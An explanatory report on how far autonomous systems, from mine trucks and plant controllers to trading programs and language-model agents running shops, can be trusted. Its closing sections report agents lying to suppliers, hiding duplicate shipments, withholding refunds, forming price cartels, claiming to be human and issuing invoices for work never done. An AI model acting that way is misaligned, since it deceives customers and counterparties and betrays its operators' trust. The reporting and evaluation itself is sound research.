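Incident reports show how incidents happen, though they can't establish a rate either. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 summaries of incidents with driverless trucks that Western Australia's mining regulator published between January 2010 and May 2021. The most common type, with 18 cases, was a vehicle with a driver entering a driverless truck's permission line. Seven of those ended in a collision.

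One of the seven happened on a night shift in August 2014. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* gives the sequence:

1. Staff released a new turning loop in the control system, so that trucks could line up beneath an excavator. Nobody marked the new intersection on the ground or told drivers what it was for.
2. A control-room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at the intersection and drive the loop.
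3. A water cart was approaching from the opposite direction. It had a screen for monitoring the truck's path, but its driver did not realise that the truck was about to turn across the road.
4. The truck detected the cart in its path. It was travelling at about 40 km/h, or 11 metres a second, and could not stop in time.
5. The water-cart driver saw what was happening and tried to get out of the way, but the vehicles collided. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck suffered significant damage.

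According to the regulator, the causes included poor procedures for changing roads in the control system. The truck followed a road on its map, while the driver relied on a road layout that no longer matched that map.

The same kind of mismatch caused incidents elsewhere. In 2018 somebody entered the wrong boundary for a driverless drilling rig, which crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers called the control room, and the rig stopped about 15 metres from a drill with an operator. Pascoe and colleagues also found that driverless trucks entered active work areas when people in light vehicles forgot to lock those areas on the map. A human driver might have noticed the cones or the people even when the map was wrong.

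Screens in the other vehicles help only if drivers can read them in time. In one near miss, a driver could not find the truck's permission line and zoomed out to look for it. By then, both vehicles were entering the intersection. In another, the driver was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats instead of at the road. A third driver passed within 10 metres of a truck that had braked, possibly because he trusted it to stop.

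### When stopping is not enough

Driverless trucks brake in response to almost every problem, but braking doesn't always make the situation safe. Ten of the 53 summaries describe trucks losing their grip on wet roads, sometimes because a water truck had just sprayed the road. In one case, an empty truck was going down a ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels slipped. It slowed to 9 km/h, left its programmed path, braked hard and slid into the bank. An analysis of its data found that the truck had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues question whether hard braking was the best response to a slide.

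Controllers can slow the trucks down, but they may not know when the road is slippery. They depend on colleagues in the pit to tell them about its condition, and mines increasingly place control rooms far from the site. Driverless trucks collided with each other after rain, once in 2019 and once in 2020. Nobody was at risk in either collision, but someone could have been hurt if one of the vehicles had been a pickup with a driver.

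A stopped truck can also start again. In December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage at a mine failed, and two trucks stopped as they should. The mine sent two operators to drive them away manually. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) and the Queensland white paper report that staff then deactivated the light vehicles nearby. This removed the protective boundaries that were holding the trucks in place, and the trucks resumed their work.

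One operator was getting into the cab of his truck when it moved forward. He applied the brake and switched to manual control. The other was about to board the second truck when its horn sounded and it drove off, and he stepped clear. Neither had noticed the trucks' status lights, and the trucks had not detected that a person was about to board. As Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out, every system had worked as designed. The regulator recommended that mines define the state in which a truck is safe to approach and make that state easy to recognise in the field.

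Checks for broken parts alone would miss accidents like this one, so the white paper recommends also studying how people and machines affect each other while everything is working.

Recent regulatory material gives less detail than the 53 summaries. NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists collisions involving driverless equipment among the events that mines must guard against. It names five main controls, including road design, separating people from vehicles and collision detection, but gives no incident counts. WorkSafe WA's *Reportable incidents* states that mines report vehicle incidents "too frequently", referring to mine vehicles in general. The detailed summaries stop in May 2021, when the world had less than a third as many driverless trucks as in 2025.

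### Trains, lorries and taxis

Rio Tinto also runs driverless ore trains on its private railway in Western Australia. A train needs no steering, and signalling already controls which section of track each train may enter. But a loaded ore train needs a very long distance to stop, so braking may be too late if something appears on a level crossing. The railway therefore has to keep people off the track, as a mine keeps them out of a truck's path.

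A mine can require every driver on its site to have a permit, a transmitter and a screen. Driverless lorries and robotaxis use public roads, where their operators cannot require this of cyclists and other road users. Operators recover some of the advantages of a closed site by restricting vehicles to routes or districts they have mapped and to certain weather conditions.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, has published comparisons in which its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. This is a better kind of evidence than most mines offer, because it measures crashes per mile and compares them with a human benchmark. However, Waymo's own researchers did much of the work, and the result depends on how they adjust for unreported human crashes. Deaths are harder to compare. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles,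 so by the same 3/n rule a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that it does better.

Public roads also make it harder to choose a safe response after something goes wrong. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over, which is sensible after most collisions. But the pedestrian was under the car, and it dragged her along the road.

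### Why the trucks are poor evidence for language-model agents

In the published comparisons, driverless trucks on closed sites with accurate maps carry ore at least as productively as human drivers, and they probably have fewer collisions. Mines achieved this partly by adapting their sites to the trucks. They mapped the roads, fitted transmitters to other vehicles, controlled entry and installed networks to connect it all. But more than half of the 53 incidents involved a wet road or a person in the truck's path, both of which the system was supposed to handle.

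A language-model agent has no equivalent of the permission line unless somebody builds one. A truck can steer, change speed and tip its load, and a central system can check its path against those of other vehicles. An agent with access to email, accounts and plant software can combine its tools in ways that nobody has mapped. The truck record supports putting outside limits on an agent, but it doesn't show how well the agent would choose among the actions those limits allow.

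Experience with driverless trucks also builds up in a way that experience with agents may not. Forty trucks each making 35 trips a day complete about 500,000 similar trips a year. Even so, Chen and colleagues had to retune their software for each new mine, and EACON started its latest Australian project with six trucks on day shifts only, after testing them at another site. An agent might process half a million invoices correctly and still mishandle one that contains unfamiliar instructions.

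Software updates also make a system's past performance a weaker guide to how it will perform in future. Mines put considerable effort into testing new truck software, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. When a supplier replaces the language model behind an agent, the agent's past results come from the old model.

Some of the failures could still happen to agents. The 2014 truck followed a map that did not match what the water-cart driver knew, and an agent that schedules maintenance would similarly depend on records. If the database lists a pump as disconnected after a worker has reconnected it, the agent could send someone to open a running pump.

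## Can AI run a factory or a chemical plant?

The AI systems with the longest records in industry are learned controllers that each run one part of a site, such as its cooling equipment or a single distillation column. Language-model agents have also controlled machinery, but mostly in laboratories and simulations.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and a data centre uses more electricity to remove it. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Operators decided whether to apply them, and the energy used for cooling fell by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The operators said applying the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the system change the settings itself.

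Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how this worked at several data centres:

1. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks, which are programs trained on past data, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The system discarded combinations that broke its safety limits or whose effects it could not predict with confidence. It then chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
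4. The data centre's own control system checked that choice against a second set of limits before applying it.

The operators set the limits and could switch the AI off at any time, which returned the equipment to conventional rules. Google deliberately kept the limits narrow, which may be why direct control saved less than the earlier 40%. The improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system gathered data. Google measured this improvement against past performance, so other changes in those months may have contributed.

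DeepMind and Google later ran a fairer test at two commercial sites with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the first site was a university's cooling plant and the second was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller chose twelve set points and switched equipment on and off. It learned from existing records because trial and error in an occupied building would have been expensive and unsafe.

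These live A/B tests compared two ways of running the same equipment, so they are better evidence than Google's before-and-after figures. But they were short experiments at two sites, and don't show how the controller would perform over several years.

### Two valves at a chemical plant

The longest published record comes from Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials distils butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, to separate it from other hydrocarbons. Operators of one distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while heating the column with as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not achieved both.

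Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* gives the fullest account, based on a talk by an ENEOS manager. Yokogawa, the Japanese automation company that supplied the controller, sponsored the article. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it by reinforcement learning. They retrained it if they could not explain its actions or if the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and entered the settings they accepted.

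The controller started moving the valves itself only after that. It worked within fixed limits, the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran the column for 840 hours without an operator taking over and without any substandard product. At their old pace, the operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller then kept the column stable for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and used 40% less steam than manual operation. ENEOS officially adopted it in March 2023. By 2026, according to the company, it had run for more than four years with no problems caused by the model.

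Four years is a strong record for two valves, but it was reported by the companies that built and bought the controller. The 40% applies only to the steam operators had used to hold the column's level, so the percentage saved across the whole plant was smaller. ENEOS chose this column because conventional control had fallen short there. Its manager said the company did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked well, which suggests it expected much less benefit elsewhere in the plant.

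The preparation also affects the cost argument. ENEOS needed a simulator, an engineering review and six months of close human attention before it could automate one task. Repeating that for every loop in a plant with hundreds of them would be too expensive unless much of the work carried over.

A larger project began operating in 2025 at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, which belongs to the oil company Aramco. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several "autonomous control AI agents" were working there. These are learned controllers that use the same algorithm as the one at ENEOS, and they contain no language model. They control acid gas removal, in which a liquid containing chemicals called amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then drives those gases out so that the plant can reuse the liquid.

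Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a similar route to direct control. Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports that the plant now uses 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. The companies announced these preliminary savings while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

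### How far have language-model agents got?

Training a controller for each process is slow, so an agent that could read the manuals and start work would be valuable. In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed what researchers have built so far. They searched four databases in September 2025, screened 2,341 publications, and kept the 88 that described a concrete industrial application in which a language model or similar general-purpose model helped make decisions.

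They then rated each system by technology readiness level, a nine-step scale that runs from a basic idea to a system in normal use:

| Readiness levels | What they cover | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic principles to proof of concept | 14 (15.9%) |
| 4–6 | Laboratory tests to demonstration | 66 (75.0%) |
| 7–9 | Working prototype to operational use | 8 (9.1%) |

The top band includes prototypes, so fewer than eight of the systems may have been in everyday use. Of the 88 systems, 71 were meant to help a human user and 23 were meant to control equipment, including some that were meant to do both.

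The review may undercount real deployments, since companies often keep them confidential, and it does not cover systems published after September 2025. However, a more recent overview, *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), similarly concludes that industrial agents are still at an early stage, often follow workflows that people set in advance, and remain limited in process control.

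Henkel and colleagues also counted 308 mentions of limitations in the 88 publications. The most common, with 44 mentions (14.3%), was doubt about whether a system would work outside the setting where its developers had tested it. Unreliable output, including hallucination, and poor or scarce data each had 33 (10.7%). Computing cost and delay had 29 (9.4%), and sensitivity to the wording of instructions had 22 (7.1%).

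These percentages understate how common the problems are, because they are shares of all mentions rather than of publications. If no publication was counted twice, the 44 mentions of the first concern came from half of the publications. The counts also don't measure severity. A delay that hardly matters in a maintenance assistant could make an agent unsuitable for controlling a reactor.

### From a request to a moving conveyor

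Xia's doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), shows how an agent can operate real equipment. The thesis uses a production line with modules for transport, production, testing and storage. A digital twin connects the language model to the machines. This software keeps an up-to-date description of the equipment and provides functions for operating it.

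Suppose a worker asks the system to test a part and put it into storage. In outline, the request reaches the machines like this:

1. A manager agent, which is a language model with instructions for that role, splits the request into jobs for the different modules.
2. The digital twin turns signals from the machines into short text messages, for example that a part has arrived at a certain point on conveyor C1.
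3. An operator agent responsible for that module reads the messages and writes a command in a fixed format, such as one to read the part's radio tag.
4. A command handler, which is ordinary software, matches the command to one of the digital twin's functions and calls it.
5. The machine acts, the result becomes a new message, and the cycle repeats.

An early version, built on a 2022 language model, produced plans that the line could carry out for 88% of 50 requests. Xia then tested several newer models on 100 situations. GPT-4o gave the correct command in 81% of them, Llama-3-70B in 75% and the much smaller Llama-3-8B in 37%. After further training on examples of similar tasks, the larger models reached 95–100%.

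In one of the failures, conveyor C1 did not move forward when it should have. The correct response was to alert a supervisor, but the model ordered the conveyor to run in reverse to clear a possible jam. Its explanation sounded sensible, and a check for valid commands would have let the order through because it was in the right format. If a worker had been clearing a jam by hand, the reversing belt could have injured them.

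GPT-4o and the Llama models date from 2024, so today's models would probably score higher without extra training. But even a perfect score on 100 cases is weak evidence that an agent can be left unattended. By the 3/n rule applied earlier to the trucks' accident record, it rules out only error rates above about 3%. At that rate, an agent issuing one command a minute would make about 43 mistakes a day. The extra training also has a drawback, because it changes how the model responds to every input, including situations the training examples did not cover.

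### Testing a plan before the plant carries it out

One way to use an unreliable agent is to let it propose actions and have something more predictable check them. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, designed such a system for plant faults. Conventional software detects the fault, and then the system works through these steps:

1. A planning agent looks up how the plant works and chooses a state for it to move to, such as pumping through a bypass.
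2. An action agent proposes the valve positions, pump commands or set points that would get it there.
3. A simulator predicts what would happen if the plant carried out the proposal.
4. Fixed checks reject the proposal if the simulated plant breaks an operating limit, takes too long to recover or needs a valve to move faster than it can.
5. The agents receive the reasons for a rejection and try again. If they find no acceptable plan in time, a separate safety system takes over.

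The researchers tested the design only in simulations of four connected mixing tanks and of a chemical reactor. They used two small OpenAI models and simulated each fault ten times with each model. The table gives the number of runs in which the agents dealt with the fault successfully.

| Simulated fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
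| Tanks: clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Tanks: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: deposits reduce cooling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

Vyas and colleagues report that, for the tanks, the newer model succeeded in all 60 runs and the older one in 51 of 60. These totals include ten runs per model that do not appear in their breakdown by fault.

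In the reactor tests, a run counted as a failure whenever the agents ran out of attempts and a fixed fallback had to take over, even if the reactor kept running safely.

The older model's mistakes show that fixed checks can stop a bad plan but still rely on the model to propose a good one. With a weakened pump, the model always switched on the equipment it needed, but it often switched on the faulty main pump as well. Feedback from the checks corrected fewer than half of the runs that needed it. With the cooling valve stuck, feedback corrected none, because the model kept proposing settings that failed the checks.

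The test was also easier than a real emergency. The agents were told what the fault was, whereas operators often have to work that out from confusing alarms. The simulator can only test a plan against faults that have already been modelled, so it offers little protection against a new one. It is also unclear whether a separate safety system could contain the harm if the checks approved a bad plan.

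### Answers that arrive too late

A plant in trouble has a limited time in which a correction will still work:

time available = (limit − current temperature) ÷ rate of temperature rise

If a reactor is 10°C below its safe limit and warming by 0.1°C a second, the operators or the AI have 100 seconds to act before it reaches the limit. If the reaction is running away and the temperature is rising by 1°C a second, they have ten seconds.

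In the reactor tests, the newer model took about two seconds to propose an action, but a whole run took 52 seconds on average. That would be quick enough for the first reactor but far too slow for the second. A faster language model would not help much, because most of the time went on other steps, which include looking up plant data, running the simulation and checking the result. Removing the simulation would save time but also remove the protection it gives. Vyas and colleagues accept that their design is unsuitable for processes that need a response within milliseconds.

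As with the water tank, delay matters much less if the AI only changes set points. Google's system chose new settings every five minutes, and the ENEOS operators had adjusted their valves every 15. Many decisions about production and energy use are at least that slow.

### Invented facts

A language model can produce a false statement that looks just like a true one, an error known as hallucination. Suppose an agent needs the maximum pressure of a vessel whose data sheet is missing. The agent answers 16 bar because similar vessels can take that much, but this one can take only 10. The command handler could reject a command for a valve the agent had invented, but a plausible number in the right format is harder to catch.

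A fixed check would stop the agent from raising the pressure to 15 bar only if the check used the correct limit. Plants store thousands of such details in manuals and data sheets, and preparing them for an AI system by hand is expensive, so engineers may want to use a language model instead. Xia tested this on documents for 20 industrial components, and human reviewers examined 2,259 items of data the models produced. Depending on the model, 62–79% of the output was usable without correction.

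If an invented limit went uncorrected, it could end up in the data that both the agent and the check relied on. If that limit were 16 bar, the agent could propose 15 and the check would pass the plan. Three of the alarms at Buncefield failed in a similar way because they all depended on the same stuck gauge. The check is useful only if somebody has confirmed the limit from the vessel's own documents or by inspection.

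### When the plant changes

An AI system can also become less accurate while its software stays the same, because the plant no longer matches the data or the model behind it. Engineers call this drift. Deposits on a reactor's cooling surface are a common cause. The rate at which the surface removes heat is roughly:

heat removed = U × area × temperature difference

U measures how easily heat passes through the surface. Suppose U is 500 watts per square metre per degree when the surface is clean, the area is 10 square metres and the coolant is 40°C colder than the reactor. The surface then removes 200 kilowatts of heat, as much as the reaction produces. If deposits reduce U to 400, the surface removes only 160 kilowatts, and the remaining 40 kilowatts heat the reactor.

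A conventional controller would respond to the rising temperature by opening the cooling valve further, which works until the valve is fully open. After that, the plant has to feed in less material so the reaction produces less heat. The agents in the fault-handling study found this solution in most runs, but their simulator included the deposits. A simulator that still assumed a clean surface would predict that full production was safe, and the checks would approve it. A change in raw materials can cause the same problem, for example if a new supplier's feed releases more heat per litre.

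Drift affects some controllers more than others. The controller at ENEOS handled daily changes in its feedstock, and engineers kept using the same model after they modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Language-model agents have no comparable record, and Ren and colleagues list weak adaptation to changing equipment and data among the agents' main shortcomings.

Operators can detect drift by comparing the model's predicted temperatures with the plant's actual ones, provided the sensors are still accurate. They would also need to repeat some of the original tests after major maintenance or a change of supplier. A firm therefore has to subtract the cost of testing from its yearly savings for as long as the AI stays in control.

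## Can AI be trusted to trade, pay and manage a company's money?

Giving financial software authority costs a company less than automating a plant, because there are no valves or motors to connect. But the software can lose money much faster than a kiln can spoil a batch. The danger depends partly on the job. Trading means buying and selling assets such as shares. Moving money covers payments and treasury work, which means keeping enough cash in the right accounts to pay the bills. Running a business's finances means setting prices, buying inventory, making loans and dividing up a budget.

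| Job | What machines commonly decide in 2026 | Usual authority | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | When and where to place orders and, at some firms, what to buy | Bounded control | Mostly research in simulated markets |
| Moving money | Whether to accept a card payment, when to send a scheduled one | Bounded control for routine payments, approval for large ones | Trials with small balances |
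| Running finances | Air fares, small consumer loans | Bounded control for narrow decisions, advice on budgets | Experiments with small shops and start-ups |

Conventional automation and machine-learning models built for specific tasks make most of the decisions in the second column. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, UK financial firms reported that only 2% of their uses of AI made decisions fully autonomously. Most firms had not yet tried language-model agents at the time, so the share may have risen.

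### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading has the longest record of machines acting faster than people can follow. The official account of its best-known failure is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US regulators of futures and securities. The events ran roughly as follows:

1. Bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.
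2. An investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. They were worth over $4 billion, according to Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement by one of the CFTC's commissioners.
3. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains.
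4. It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In one stretch of four and a half minutes the E-mini fell by 5%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic check at CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and recovered.

The program's rule fits on one line:

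contracts to sell this minute = 9% × contracts traded in the last minute

The program sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, so it sold 900 if 10,000 had changed hands and 3,600 if 40,000 had. But volume can jump because frightened traders are passing the same contracts around, and a rule that tracks only volume then sells fastest when real buyers are scarce. A minimum price would have slowed the sale.

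The end of the fall was too quick for anyone to intervene. In CME's account, which the SEC published, the E-mini lost 12.75 points in about half a second, including the last 6 in 5 milliseconds. CME Group (2010) credits its trading pause with letting traders enter, change and cancel orders. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but SEC slides (2010) also date the rebound to the pause. Chilton stressed that no single culprit caused the crash, so the pause may have been only one of the reasons prices recovered.

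Some shares briefly traded for a penny because dealers had entered placeholder prices they never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled many of the worst trades, and CME Group called for standard rules on when to do so.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces how the router failed:

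1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, staff moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest it.
2. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
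3. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and woke the old function. Without its counter, it went on sending orders to the market after each customer's order was complete.
4. Staff tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started making the same mistake.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

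From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff also saw a huge position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not block orders.

That account's limit was $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they increased by almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at the limit could have stopped the router within about a second.

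Knight's router ran forgotten code, and the selling program of 2010 did what its user had asked. Neither was a language model or had learned its behaviour from data, so these cases are not evidence about how well an AI trader would judge a market. They do show how little time people have to correct any trading program, even one that reasons well and makes a single mistake.

### Halts, limits and kill switches

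Exchanges and brokers now use several automatic safeguards. A trading halt stops all trading in a market or a single share. CME's halt lasted five seconds, which is long enough for other programs to offer new prices but too short for a committee to make a decision. US exchanges also keep each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% for some shares, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105.

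A position limit caps how much one firm or account may hold. It has to apply to the total, because Knight's individual orders were small and only ruinous when added together. It also has to include unfilled orders, since these can become holdings a moment later.

A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones, but it cannot undo completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have been left with roughly $1.5 billion of unwanted positions. Stopping can also create a new risk, as it did when driverless trucks braked on wet ramps. Suppose a program buys shares and then sells matching futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If the switch stops the program between the two steps, the firm owns the shares without the protection.

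A broker could apply the same controls to a language-model agent. These would catch an order that was too large or too far from the market price, but not an agent that lost a little money every day within its limits.

### How learning traders can act like a cartel

Such brakes would also miss traders whose orders all look normal but who together keep prices away from what competition would produce. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether programs could learn to do this without any agreement.

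Dou and his co-authors built on a model of trading that the economist Kyle published in 1985. In that model, a few speculators have private information about what an asset is worth, while other people trade for unrelated reasons. The price responds to everyone's combined orders, so a speculator who buys heavily reveals that information and pushes the price up. The researchers first worked out when speculators could collude in theory. They then replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, and let them trade with each other repeatedly.

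A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of what each action will earn in each situation, and revises it after every trade:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how far one result shifts the estimate, and γ sets how much weight future profits get. With a high γ, a program can learn that an immediately profitable trade leads to worse conditions later.

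An invented example shows what there is to gain. Two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy between them. Each can buy either 2,500 or 3,500 shares. The table shows the first trader's profit.

| | The other buys 2,500 | The other buys 3,500 |
|---|---|---|
| First trader buys 2,500 | $12,500 | $10,000 |
| First trader buys 3,500 | $14,000 | $10,500 |

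Each trader makes more today by buying 3,500, whatever the other does. If both do so, each earns $10,500, but each would earn $12,500 if both held back. Human traders in a cartel would secretly agree to hold back.

In the simulations, the programs earned more than they would have under competition, although they exchanged no messages and were not told to collude. An earlier version of the study by Dou and colleagues describes two ways this can happen. In one, each program trades cautiously until a price movement suggests that a rival has traded aggressively, then trades aggressively itself. The threat of that response keeps them all cautious. This works when there is little enough random trading for the price to reveal a rival's move, and when many of the other investors largely ignore information about the asset's value.

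In the other route, which needs no threats, a program tries aggressive trading, has bad luck and lowers its estimate of how profitable that is. It then stops trading aggressively, so it never gets the results that would correct its mistake. If all the programs learn this way, they all become too cautious, which raises profits for all of them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, calls this "artificial stupidity" and says it can persist even in efficient markets. Either way, prices carry less information, and other investors find it harder to trade without moving the price.

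Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and by the study's own account there was none. He has a point about the word, and the distinction matters for proving guilt in court, but it makes no difference to an investor who gets a worse price.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond simulations. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) reports that researchers disagree about whether such outcomes are real collusion or a side effect of crude programs that explore too little. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes one model in which five or more competitors were enough to restore competitive prices, and another in which adding competitors did not necessarily help. Crude programs can't be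 the whole explanation, because *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports above-competitive prices from more advanced programs too.

Language-model agents can also collude in a more familiar way, by writing to each other. The 2026 survey describes simulated auctions in which sellers colluded more when they could communicate, though the tendency varied from model to model.

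### A simulated year with a vending machine

Running a business requires slower decisions than trading, but many more kinds of them. The best-known test comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that studies how AI agents behave when they run businesses. The original version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that collapsed because the agent misread delivery dates, forgot its orders or got stuck in long, irrelevant exchanges and rarely recovered.

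Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder test in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end.

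Results have improved quickly. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), the two best models finished with about 30 times their starting balance of $500. The table subtracts the starting balance and the cost of running the model.

| Model | Final balance | AI fees for the year | Gain after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
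| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

After fees, Astra's lead over the much cheaper Sol shrinks to $381, which is small compared with the variation between runs. No model comes close to the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could make in the year, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. That is four times Astra's balance, but the figure is a calculation that nobody has tested by having people play the full year.

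Some agents made money in ways that would worry an employer. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, then told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but failed to get. The second supplier matched the false price. Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. Andon Labs counted a statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made up the number.

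When AI agents ran competing vending machines at one simulated location and could email each other, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. In one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times but never took part.

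Under the test's instructions, only the bank balance counted, which encouraged some of this dishonesty. A real company that gave its purchasing agent only a profit target would be doing much the same. But dishonesty was not necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs never caught Astra, the top scorer, in a lie.

### Shops with real customers

Project Vend tested the same job in a real shop instead of a simulator. Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, in part because staff persuaded Claudius to give steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Claudius also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* adds that it promised refunds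 it never paid.

For a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and better tools, added another agent as chief executive, and reported better results. A trial at the Wall Street Journal's offices in December 2025 also used a shopkeeper agent and a chief executive agent, which had $1,000. But they ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

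Andon Labs has since given an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and two human employees to run a shop in San Francisco. The rent is $7,500 a month, so the money would cover only 13 months of rent without sales. In September 2026 the company let outsiders use the platform behind its shop, café and other ventures. The platform gives agents access to bank accounts. The company's own ventures were still losing money, according to a Russian news report, *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026).

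Shorter trials have gone no better. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over an existing phone app with $350 and had $250.50 left after 24 hours, with no new revenue. In the company's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents were given $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and earned nothing. After email providers blocked its messages, one agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. The agents' AI fees came to about $2,800, far more than the roughly $360 they spent in the real world.

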